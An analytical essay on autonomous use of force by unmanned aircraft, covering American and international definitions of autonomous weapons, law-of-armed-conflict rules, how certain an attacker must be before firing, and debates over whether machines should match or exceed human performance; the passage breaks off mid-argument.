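# Autonomous use of force by unmanned aircraft: decision thresholds, performance requirements and liability

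## What does it mean for an unmanned aircraft to decide to fire?

Armed forces have regularly used armed unmanned aircraft, which fly with no one aboard, since 2001. For most of that time, a crew on the ground has watched the video, chosen the target and released the weapon over a radio or satellite link. Software can now do parts of that work, and in a few weapons it can do all of it. An autonomous weapon system is one that can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator after someone has switched it on.

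Weapons with some of this ability have existed for decades. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, lists the Mk-24 "Fido" as the first mass-produced American example. Aircraft began dropping this torpedo in May 1943, and it homed on the sound of German submarines. Later designs looked for their own targets, but only in narrow settings. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 sat in deep water, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. The war in Ukraine has created pressure to loosen such limits, because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and most drones are useless without it.

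Governments have to settle how certain a system must be before it fires, how well it must perform, and who is responsible when it attacks the wrong target. People disagree about whether meeting a measured standard could justify handing the decision to the system. Here, an unmanned aircraft "decides" to fire when no person has chosen the particular thing it attacks. The word is shorthand and does not imply that the aircraft deliberates.

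### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the whole sequence the "kill chain", and CNAS calls it the "detect-to-engage" sequence. A sensor detects something, and a person or system identifies it and selects it as a target. A person with engagement authority, the power under orders and rules to decide that a target may be attacked, authorises the attack. The weapon is then released, and afterwards somebody assesses what it hit. Strictly, an engagement is only the later part of this sequence, from the decision to fire on a selected target to the effect of the attack.

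| Step | Remotely piloted aircraft | Drone with automatic terminal guidance | Loitering munition that searches for targets | Uncrewed combat aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew, with software aids | Pilot | Machine | Machine, or a crewed aircraft sharing its data |
| Identify | Crew | Pilot | Machine, against stored signatures | Depends on the orders given |
| Select | Crew | Pilot | Machine | Depends on the orders given |
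| Authorise | Crew's commander | Commander | Commander, once, before launch | Person in another aircraft or on the ground |
| Release | Crew | Machine flies the last stretch | Machine | Machine, on command |
| Assess | Crew | Crew of a second drone, if there is one | Often nobody | Machine and people together |

In the Ukraine war, it takes three to six people for one small strike drone to hit one target, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Terminal guidance replaces the pilot only for the last few seconds. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the dive even if the signal drops.

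The term "loitering munition", for a weapon that circles over an area before diving, covers weapons with quite different degrees of human control. Operators largely piloted the earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only at the final dive, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds, attacks and destroys enemy radars by itself. With the Harpy, a person gives authorisation first, and the machine then detects, identifies and selects the target. CNAS makes the same distinction, based on whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon finds the target after activation.

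Uncrewed combat aircraft, jets built to fly alongside crewed fighters, may or may not select their own targets, depending on their orders. If a pilot points to four approaching bombers and orders the uncrewed aircraft to shoot them down, the pilot has selected the targets. If the pilot assigns it a block of sky and tells it to shoot down anything hostile, the aircraft selects them. The airframe and missile are the same in both cases, and most of the software may be too.

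### The American definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) has three categories, based on who selects the targets. Autonomous weapon systems are those described at the start. Operator-supervised systems are a subset of these, designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Semi-autonomous systems are intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

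As long as a person chooses the target, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The definitions apply whether or not the force is lethal.

Journalists and academics more often speak of a person "in the loop" (the machine waits for a human action), "on the loop" (a human watches and can intervene) or out of it. The directive requires that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. As CNAS stresses, it does not require a human in or on the loop. Yet according to a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a human "has always been in the loop" under the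 directive when the Department uses autonomous capabilities. That may be a fair description of American practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's central definition, which describes weapons that select and engage targets without a human in the loop.

### Why "select and engage" is disputed

Part of the difficulty is the phrase "specific target group". The directive gives the examples of a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks, and excludes general classes such as a model of tank. Within a group that qualifies, the weapon may choose the individual targets. CNAS describes an American bomb, the CBU-105, that scatters 40 small munitions over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, each of which picks out its own armoured vehicle. The Department counts such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

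Just Security tests this with a harder case. Reconnaissance finds a formation of tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones hunt for them one by one? Arguably, the human choice has lapsed by then. A drone looking for "tanks somewhere around here" is looking for a type of target inside a boundary. This is close to what the directive rules out, but it does not specify how closely a group must stay together or for how long.

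A weapon may also be capable of more than its owners let it do. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. The directive only partly supports this, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the purpose of approval, even if its operators habitually leave the autonomous mode off. A weapon is harder to classify if its maker never declared an autonomous mode but could add one with a software update.

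In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) object instead that the standard definition is far too broad. Read literally, it covers landmines, missile interceptors, combat dogs and perhaps even a chatbot that picks foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. Some of these examples are weak objections to the directive itself, which expressly excludes mines and cyberspace capabilities. The objection is stronger in debates where people use the directive's wording without its exclusions. Lundgren and Wood also object to the word "can", because on a strict reading a broken autonomous weapon no longer counts as one, and they would add "if properly functioning".

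Narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since softened the wording. In 2026 the United Nations expert group agreed to define *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, in essence, as systems able to identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the operator. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that shoots down only missiles would still qualify, because the debris can kill people on the ground. They propose a broad base definition to which lawyers or engineers add terms for the system at hand. This seems sensible, though people would then have to agree on which terms to add.

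### Is the targeting software a weapon?

On 5 June 2026 a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December.

CSIS used the occasion to propose a larger change, defining an autonomous weapon system to include any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as command software. It argues that people still picture the autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, while the choice of target is moving into command software that merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks to hundreds of drones and may soon determine what to strike. On this view, if the directive's safeguards cover only the munition, they miss the software where the decision is made.

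Taken that far, the proposal may change less than it seems to. The NATO definition that Lundgren and Wood cite already includes *all related equipment* in a weapon system, along with the weapon or weapons themselves. On that reading, command software that picks targets and sends drones to hit them with no person in between would already be part of an autonomous weapon system. Spelling this out would still be useful, because a program office that buys only the software could otherwise claim it is not buying a weapon.

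CSIS then goes further and would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This differs from the test of who selects the target, because a program that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve can lead to a kill, and so can one that merely reports where enemy vehicles are. The directive treats pointing out targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function because the operator still chooses. It is fair to ask whether an operator with a long list and little time really does choose, but that question concerns the quality of human judgment, and relabelling the software would not answer it. Just Security proposes only that the update state explicitly where planning agents of this kind fall in the present categories, which is now unclear. This proposal is easier to apply because it keeps the test of who selects the target.

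### How commanders delegate the authority to fire

No soldier or aircrew has unlimited authority to engage targets. Political leaders and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom a force may use weapons. These rules may require positive identification, reserve decisions about certain targets for a higher commander, or let anyone return fire. Air defence units also work under weapons control orders. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. A commander who moves from tight to free therefore allows crews to fire at unidentified aircraft.

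Automatic modes extend this practice to machines. According to CNAS, the Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on warships have had them since the 1980s, for raids too large and fast for people to handle one missile at a time. Once a commander switches the mode on, the system selects and engages targets by itself. Operators watch and can take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area. The commander has approved in advance every attack that meets the system's criteria, without seeing any of the targets.

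Nobody disputes that a commander may do this to protect a ship. An aircraft that searches for targets is a harder case because it leaves the area its commander knows about. American designers have restricted such weapons to targets that match a library of approved signatures, and have limited the area and duration of the search. Such operating limits define the places, times, target types and conditions in which a system may act, and they express much of the commander's intention. The directive requires a system that cannot finish an engagement within these limits to stop or request an operator's input.

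The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small loitering munition developed in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. Its tests succeeded, but defence leaders declined to field it because the risk of an unintended engagement (force against people or objects the operators did not mean to target) rose with the size of the area and the length of the search. A data link would have let a person check each target, but it would have added cost and a new vulnerability.

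### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Whoever holds engagement authority must use it within the law. The main written source of that law is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts its three basic rules as customary law, with some disagreement over detail. All three rules are addressed to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks.

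Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. An aircraft can identify a radar by comparing its emissions with a stored library, but a person's status is much harder to store in a library because it can depend on what he did a minute ago. The Protocol also forbids weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, and Lundgren and Wood argue that a system able to rewrite its own programming in the field would break that rule.

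Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can perhaps estimate how many people are near a truck, but the military advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan and on what else has happened that day. With an autonomous weapon, a person therefore has to judge that advantage beforehand, for targets the weapon has not yet found.

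The duty to take precautions in attack applies throughout the sequence. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Once a drone has lost its communications link, only its own software can cancel or suspend the attack.

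### What is flying in late 2026

In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian forces use about 400 types. Navigation assistance and automatic target recognition are routine. Ukraine's Delta software shows units where drones and enemy forces are, keeps drones out of one another's way and analyses video with AI. Russia is building an equivalent called Svod. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose the target groups on Russian airfields. Just Security reports that the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, rank targets by computer vision and detonate on impact.

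It is less certain whether anyone has fielded a drone that does everything itself. The main candidate is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in use since February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent, writing that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and, later in the same paper, that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The evidence comes largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and a capability found in a captured drone does not show how its crews use it. In an earlier case, a 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection, but the manufacturer disputes that they were acting autonomously.

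Uncrewed combat aircraft are at an earlier stage. The Turkish company Baykar announced in late November 2025 that its Kızılelma had hit a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, made by Boeing, shot down a target drone. According to Boeing, a crewed fighter found and tracked the target, the MQ-28 moved into position, and an operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

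The US Air Force calls its version collaborative combat aircraft. In June 2026 it ordered production of two models, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, along with separate mission autonomy software (D'Urso, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, 2026). In July the YFQ-44A fired the programme's first live missile (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). By September Anduril had checked the fit of air-to-ground weapons on it and flown it in formation with F-35 fighters (D'Urso, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, 2026). The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November (DefenseScoop, *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026). Both aircraft fired at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, so the tests show that they can release a weapon but provide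 no evidence that software can tell a hostile aircraft from an airliner. Both are due to join an exercise called Emerald Flag in December, and the Air Force wants more than 150 such aircraft before the end of the decade.

The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The command is due to reach its first operational capability on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Just Security found no report that American forces already use autonomous weapons to attack rather than defend, and no direct official denial.

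## How certain must an attacker be before using force?

The law of armed conflict permits attacks when some doubt about the target remains. It does not specify how much doubt is acceptable, and governments that accept the same rules interpret them differently. Armed forces have tolerated this ambiguity because a person made the final judgement. For software to decide whether to fire, somebody must choose a decision threshold, which is how certain the system must be that a target is lawful before it uses force.

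### The duty to verify and the rule of doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, meaning everything practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If doubt remains, a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" under Article 50, and attackers must presume under Article 52 that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not being used to support the enemy's military effort.

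The legal scholar Adil Haque examines a failure of verification in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*. In September 2015 coalition aircraft destroyed two homes belonging to the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. Intelligence reports had placed Islamic State in a neighbouring building. The coalition had watched the homes by drone for a total of 95 minutes over three days and filmed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which it interpreted as "access control". It saw no weapons but gave this little weight because fighters often hide them. The coalition's report found the strike lawful.

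Haque objects that men opening a gate is just as consistent with a family home. An observation that is equally likely whether a building is military or civilian does not change the odds that it is military. Another week of the same footage could have made the analysts more confident without justification. To verify the target, they had to look for something an ordinary household would not produce.

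There is no settled rule on how much remaining doubt rules out an attack. According to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), the diplomats who negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s left the question open. They rejected one amendment that would have protected a person until his status was established, and another that would have protected him until there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act from him.

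Governments have since set their own thresholds for doubt. The Netherlands gives people the benefit of any uncertainty, and Spain takes a similar position. Britain and France apply the rule only to "substantial doubt", and add that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or hold a military position. That reservation is weaker for an aircraft with no crew to protect, though soldiers on the ground may still need the strike.

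The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says that how much doubt is permissible depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. Under a 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare, the question is whether the doubt would have made a reasonable attacker in the same position hold back. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander test. There is broad agreement that, at a minimum, nobody may attack on speculation alone.

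Converting any of this into a percentage would be hard. Under the reasonable commander test, people are judged by the information and time they had, so an estimate of 90 percent might be enough for a squad under fire but not for a headquarters that could have watched for another week. A percentage also leaves out the quality of the evidence. A single tip and a month of surveillance might both support an estimate of 90 percent, but one more hour of watching could easily overturn the estimate based on the tip. Few attackers could state an honest percentage, because they would need a record of how often similar judgements had proved right.

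### The American position on the presumption

The Defense Department long rejected any presumption of civilian status. Its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, said that customary law contained no such presumption and argued that one would demand an unrealistic degree of certainty in combat. It also argued that enemies might exploit the resulting hesitation by hiding among civilians. The Department reversed its position in July 2023. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. A footnote adds that the presumption does not bring courtroom rules of evidence into combat.

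Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two professors at West Point, criticise the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published in Articles of War. They argue that the Protocol protects people in cases of doubt, whereas the manual presumes civilian status at the start of every attack, which could make soldiers hesitate even when a target's status is clear. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) goes further, arguing that the new duty could endanger both civilians and soldiers. An analysis in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, includes the argument that the old manual already came close to stating the presumption.

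The change may well matter little to a soldier who already expects to need a reason before shooting. It has a definite meaning for software, because the designer must choose what the system does when it cannot classify an object, and the presumption requires it to hold fire. But the word "indicates" does not specify how much evidence is enough to overcome the presumption.

The presumption is also in tension with a "weapons free" order, which lets air defence crews fire at unidentified aircraft. A commander can reconcile the two only if, before giving the order, they have good grounds to believe that no civilian aircraft are in the airspace it covers.

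Verification requires staff as well as rules. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that helped planners limit civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since Hegseth made deep cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme against the advice of senior officers. They add that the Pentagon may partly restore it. The timing alone does not show that the cuts caused the deaths, but a duty to do whatever is feasible becomes weaker in practice when a government dismisses the people who would carry it out.

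### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American forces adopted "positive identification" as a standard for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. It means a "reasonable certainty" that the proposed target is a legitimate military one. Israel described its own standard for the 2014 Gaza conflict in the same words.

Military lawyers do not treat "reasonable certainty" as a fixed level. Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* quotes the Army lawyer John Merriam, who thinks the standard may come close to certainty for a senior headquarters with good intelligence and plenty of time, but may be far lower for a small unit in a firefight. No published standard appears to have replaced positive identification. Rules of engagement can use the same term for a stricter requirement than the law's, so one cannot tell from the term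 alone what a particular force requires.

The "near certainty" standard comes from a policy that President Obama issued in 2013 for strikes on suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. Before using lethal force, officials generally had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be injured or killed. Later presidents changed the first condition more than the second.

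| Policy | Certainty about the target | Certainty that noncombatants will be unharmed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | 2013–2017 |
| Trump, 2017 | Censored in the public text; reportedly reasonable certainty that the target is present | Near certainty | 2017–2022, and again since 30 January 2025 |
| Biden, 2022 | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved terrorist group | Near certainty | 2022–2025 |

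The current rules are the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which President Trump reinstated on 30 January 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). They allow variations from their own standards, as did the White House's 2022 *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. In early 2025, Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on commanders and widened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

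An attacker can be certain that an attack is lawful without being certain that a named person is present. For example, if a house holds only enemy fighters, an attacker may strike it without knowing whether their leader is inside. The condition about noncombatants may do more to protect people from mistaken identity. Just Security points out that an official can hardly be nearly certain that no noncombatant will die without being nearly certain that the target is a combatant. But the condition could also be read as covering only bystanders, and the government has not made clear which reading it uses.

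When a strike is planned over weeks against someone who poses no immediate threat, there is so much time for further checking that the law itself may require something close to near certainty. Just Security makes this argument, which follows from the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. According to PBS, the Obama administration described its standards as stricter than the law, but that is only partly right.

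No administration has published a number for "near certainty". Just Security, assessing the 2022 rules, noted that a recent strike in Somalia under that standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. One such case is compatible with a threshold of either 95 percent or 99.9 percent, and distinguishing between them would require a count of strikes and errors.

### Deriving a threshold from two kinds of error

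The required certainty can be calculated simply. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, given everything known about it. *H* is the harm of a false engagement, which is an attack on someone or something that it is unlawful to attack. *M* is the harm of a missed engagement, which is a failure to attack a lawful target that should have been attacked.

If the attacker fires, the target is unlawful with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the attacker holds fire, the expected harm is *p* × *M*. Firing does less expected harm when

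*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *H*,

which rearranges to

***p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)**.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a false engagement is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. A commander who sets the threshold at 95 percent is accepting that one false engagement is no worse than 19 missed ones. Among 100 engagements made at exactly 95 percent certainty, about five would hit the wrong target.

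*M* depends heavily on what happens after the attacker holds fire. Suppose that losing the target for good would do one unit of harm and a false engagement would do 19. If holding fire always loses the target, the threshold is 95 percent. If the drone can circle back and would then lose the target only one time in ten, *M* falls to about a tenth of a unit and the threshold rises to about 99.5 percent. An aircraft with hours of fuel should therefore have a higher threshold than one on its last minute of battery, even when both detect the same truck. This also explains part of the difference between a headquarters and a squad under fire.

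Schmitt and Schauss similarly argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. An attack passes their test if the value of the military effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, is greater than the harm of hitting a protected person or object, multiplied by the probability of doing so.

They break the probabilities down further. The attack achieves its effect only if the attacker identifies the target correctly, the weapon destroys it, and its destruction leads to the military result. It causes the harm only if the attacker misidentifies the target and the weapon works. When the target is a person, the weapon is about equally likely to kill a fighter or a civilian, so that probability cancels out. If *M* is the military value multiplied by the chance that killing the target brings the desired result, the rule reduces to *H* / (*H* + *M*).

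The factor does not cancel for buildings. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a civilian structure mistaken for a hardened military facility. A bomb is more likely to destroy the civilian structure, and if it is twice as likely, a threshold of 95 percent rises to 38/39, or about 97.4 percent.

Both authors insist that their formulas should not be applied mechanically, because nobody can put an exact value on a military effect. Yet an autonomous weapon must apply some rule mechanically. *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), by a US Air Force pilot, proposes that political leaders or commanders set the level of confidence a weapon must reach before firing, with different levels for different types of target. If the weapon could not reach that level, it would not fire, and the mission might fail. Whoever accepted a lower level would remain responsible for the extra risk.

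A person still makes the value judgement, but again in advance. A commander may know how much a missile launcher usually matters but not whether a particular one has broken down. The level in the proposal is also the confidence that an object matches a stored image or profile, not the probability that attacking it is lawful.

### Can a civilian's immunity be traded?

When *M* is larger than *H*, the rule can let an attacker shoot someone who is probably a civilian. If missing the target would be nine times as bad as killing the wrong person, for example, the threshold drops to 10 percent. This is Haque's main objection to what he calls the "Balancing Approach" in *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012). He argues that in some situations it would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

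Under Haque's alternative, a soldier must at minimum reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, however great the military advantage of attacking. In his later writing, this belief requires a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm a mistake either way would cause, but killing an innocent person counts for more than failing to save one.

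Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men are not currently threatening anyone, the soldier must be "reasonably convinced", the highest of Haque's levels, that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, a lower level of confidence is enough. The minimum level, reasonable belief, is enough only if they seem about to attack a substantially larger group.

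Suppose, for illustration, that killing one civilian is ten times as bad as failing to save one. The threshold for an attack that saves one person is then 10/11, or about 91 percent. It falls to 50 percent if the attack saves ten people, and to about 9 percent if it saves a hundred. The extra weight on killing therefore raises the threshold in ordinary cases, but when the stakes are high enough it still allows an attack on someone who is probably a civilian, which Haque's minimum rules out.

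Kimberly Ferzan, replying to Haque in *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), would set the minimum at a preponderance of the evidence, partly because a test of what soldiers believe raises conceptual and practical problems. She also thinks that giving killing extra weight above the minimum counts the same consideration twice. Her minimum is easier to apply to an autonomous weapon, which has evidence but arguably no beliefs. Under Haque's, the commander would have to hold the belief, but may know nothing about the particular person the weapon finds.

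Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law. They defend their own balancing by analogy with proportionality, which allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because proportionality concerns people near a lawful target. Here the possible civilian is the person the attacker is aiming at, and the law forbids attacks on civilians whatever the advantage. Schmitt and Schauss can answer that the attacker is aiming at a supposed fighter, and that states have never held that any doubt at all bars an attack.

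That answer works against the demand for complete certainty, which would rule out nearly all attacks, but it does not show that military value can justify any level of doubt, however great. It is also troubling that the attacker sets the values of both *H* and *M*, while people with no say in the choice bear most of *H*.

A defensible rule would therefore use *H* / (*H* + *M*) only to raise the threshold above a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 90 percent, the threshold would stay at 90 if the formula gave 60, but rise to 99 if the formula gave 99. The formula cannot supply the minimum. Haque's and Ferzan's arguments support a minimum above even odds, and governments that give civilians the benefit of any doubt would set it much higher.

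Either way, the attacker must first do what is feasible to reduce the doubt. Haque argues that soldiers must accept whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty, or hold their fire. This duty should be stricter for an uncrewed aircraft, because the attacker can send it lower for a closer look and risk only the aircraft. The cost of losing it is a poor reason to fire without the required certainty.

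### Why certainty about the target is not enough

Suppose software correctly identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher, with 99.9 percent certainty, and the launcher is parked against an apartment block. The identification meets the certainty threshold, but the attack may still be disproportionate because of the people in the building. Schmitt and Schauss note that if identification were perfect, the comparison would no longer include harm from misidentification, and proportionality would become the central issue.

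To judge proportionality, the attacker must estimate how many civilians are nearby and how likely the weapon is to hurt them, which depends on its accuracy, the terrain, the weather and what is inside the target. Hitting a fuel depot, for example, may start a fire that burns down the surrounding street. The attacker must also estimate whether the attack will produce the expected military advantage, and a vague hope of shortening the war does not count as one.

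A single score that combined identification and proportionality would be dangerous, because a very confident identification could offset a large number of expected civilian deaths. A disproportionate attack is unlawful even when the target is certainly military, and an attack on a probable civilian is unlawful even if no bystanders are present. An attack would therefore need to pass separate tests for identification and proportionality.

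### The stricter standard for law enforcement

The rules above apply in armed conflict, where a soldier may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, even while they sleep. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows police to use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life against an imminent threat. They must use arrest, a warning or lesser force where any of these would work.

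Police must establish different facts from those the military rule requires, so raising the military threshold would not make the two rules equivalent. A police officer needs good reason to believe that someone will die or suffer grave injury without immediate force, and that nothing milder would prevent it. An officer who is certain that a man is a wanted murderer may still have no right to shoot him as he walks down the street. Even perfect facial recognition by a drone would therefore do almost nothing to justify force under the police rule.

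The distinction matters for American attacks on boats in the Caribbean Sea and the eastern Pacific, which began in September 2025. The White House describes them as strikes against drug trafficking groups designated as terrorist organisations, and justifies them as self-defence. If these attacks are not part of an armed conflict, even near certainty that a boat belongs to traffickers would not make it lawful to kill the people on board.

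## Should the machine match people, exceed them, or be barred whatever its score?

A decision threshold governs each individual attack. Before a government lets a machine apply one, it must also decide how well the machine has to perform over many attacks. Most proposals compare the machine with people. Some lawyers ask only that it do as well as a person would, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin wants it to do better. A government could also set a standard that doesn't depend on human performance. Several humanitarian organisations would ban at least some of these weapons however few mistakes they made.

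### Doing as well as a person

The legal argument for requiring machines only to match people is that the same law applies whichever weapon an attacker uses. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher write that "more may not be asked of autonomous weapon systems than of human-operated systems" (quoted in *Taming Killer Robots*, 2019, by the US Air Force lawyer Adam Cook). In their view, even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants may be lawful in some environments, presumably those without civilians.

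*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, also argues on moral grounds that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these comply with the law as well as the average drone with a person in the loop. Fewer soldiers would then suffer the psychological harm of killing or carry the guilt.

Those benefits go to the attacker's own people, while a machine that only matches a human crew leaves civilians in as much danger as before. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the weapon has to lower civilians' risk because they have not agreed to have it used near them. Matching a human crew may therefore satisfy the law without justifying the change to the people the machine endangers.

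### Doing better than soldiers

Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, would require machines to obey the law better than people do, without making missions less effective. Soldiers still kill civilians out of revenge, fear, frustration or inexperience, despite some 150 years of humanitarian law. A machine has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain. It has no anger or fear to cloud its judgement, and it need not distort new information to fit an earlier assumption, as people under stress tend to do. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, to combine information from more sources faster, and to report violations by the soldiers around them.

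Arkin thinks there might even be a moral duty to use such a machine if it saved civilian lives. But he expects progress to be slow and limited to narrow situations where the machine works alongside soldiers. He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

Arkin's team also built a prototype of what he calls an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It works in stages:

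1. It checks that the target has been identified with the certainty required for the mission.
2. It checks a list of prohibitions taken from the law and the rules of engagement, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Any breach blocks the attack.
3. It checks that at least one active rule requires the attack. Mere permission is not enough.
4. It searches for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least other damage. It then compares that damage with a limit, which rises with the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5.

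In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

This design tests identification and proportionality separately, but the simulations assumed that the drone had identified its targets correctly. A rule against attacking civilians does not protect a civilian whom the software has labelled a fighter. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure correct identification when fighters wear no uniform and even people struggle to tell them from civilians.

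Arkin is also inconsistent about what the machine should be better at. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, the test is whether it outperforms soldiers on noncombatant casualties. Lawful attacks kill civilians too, so a machine could break the law less often than soldiers do and still kill more civilians if its owners used it for many more attacks.

### A standard without a human yardstick

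Engineers specify the loads, temperatures and floods a bridge must withstand, and for how many years, rather than comparing its safety with that of a ferry run by a person. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the "tolerance level". They consider whether the level should be absolute for autonomous weapons, so that somebody is to blame for every civilian the weapon wrongly kills.

They make a good case for the absolute standard before rejecting it. The weapon exposes civilians to a new risk they never accepted, while the soldiers who would otherwise have fought are safe, so the attacker seems to have shifted danger from its own troops to the other side's civilians.

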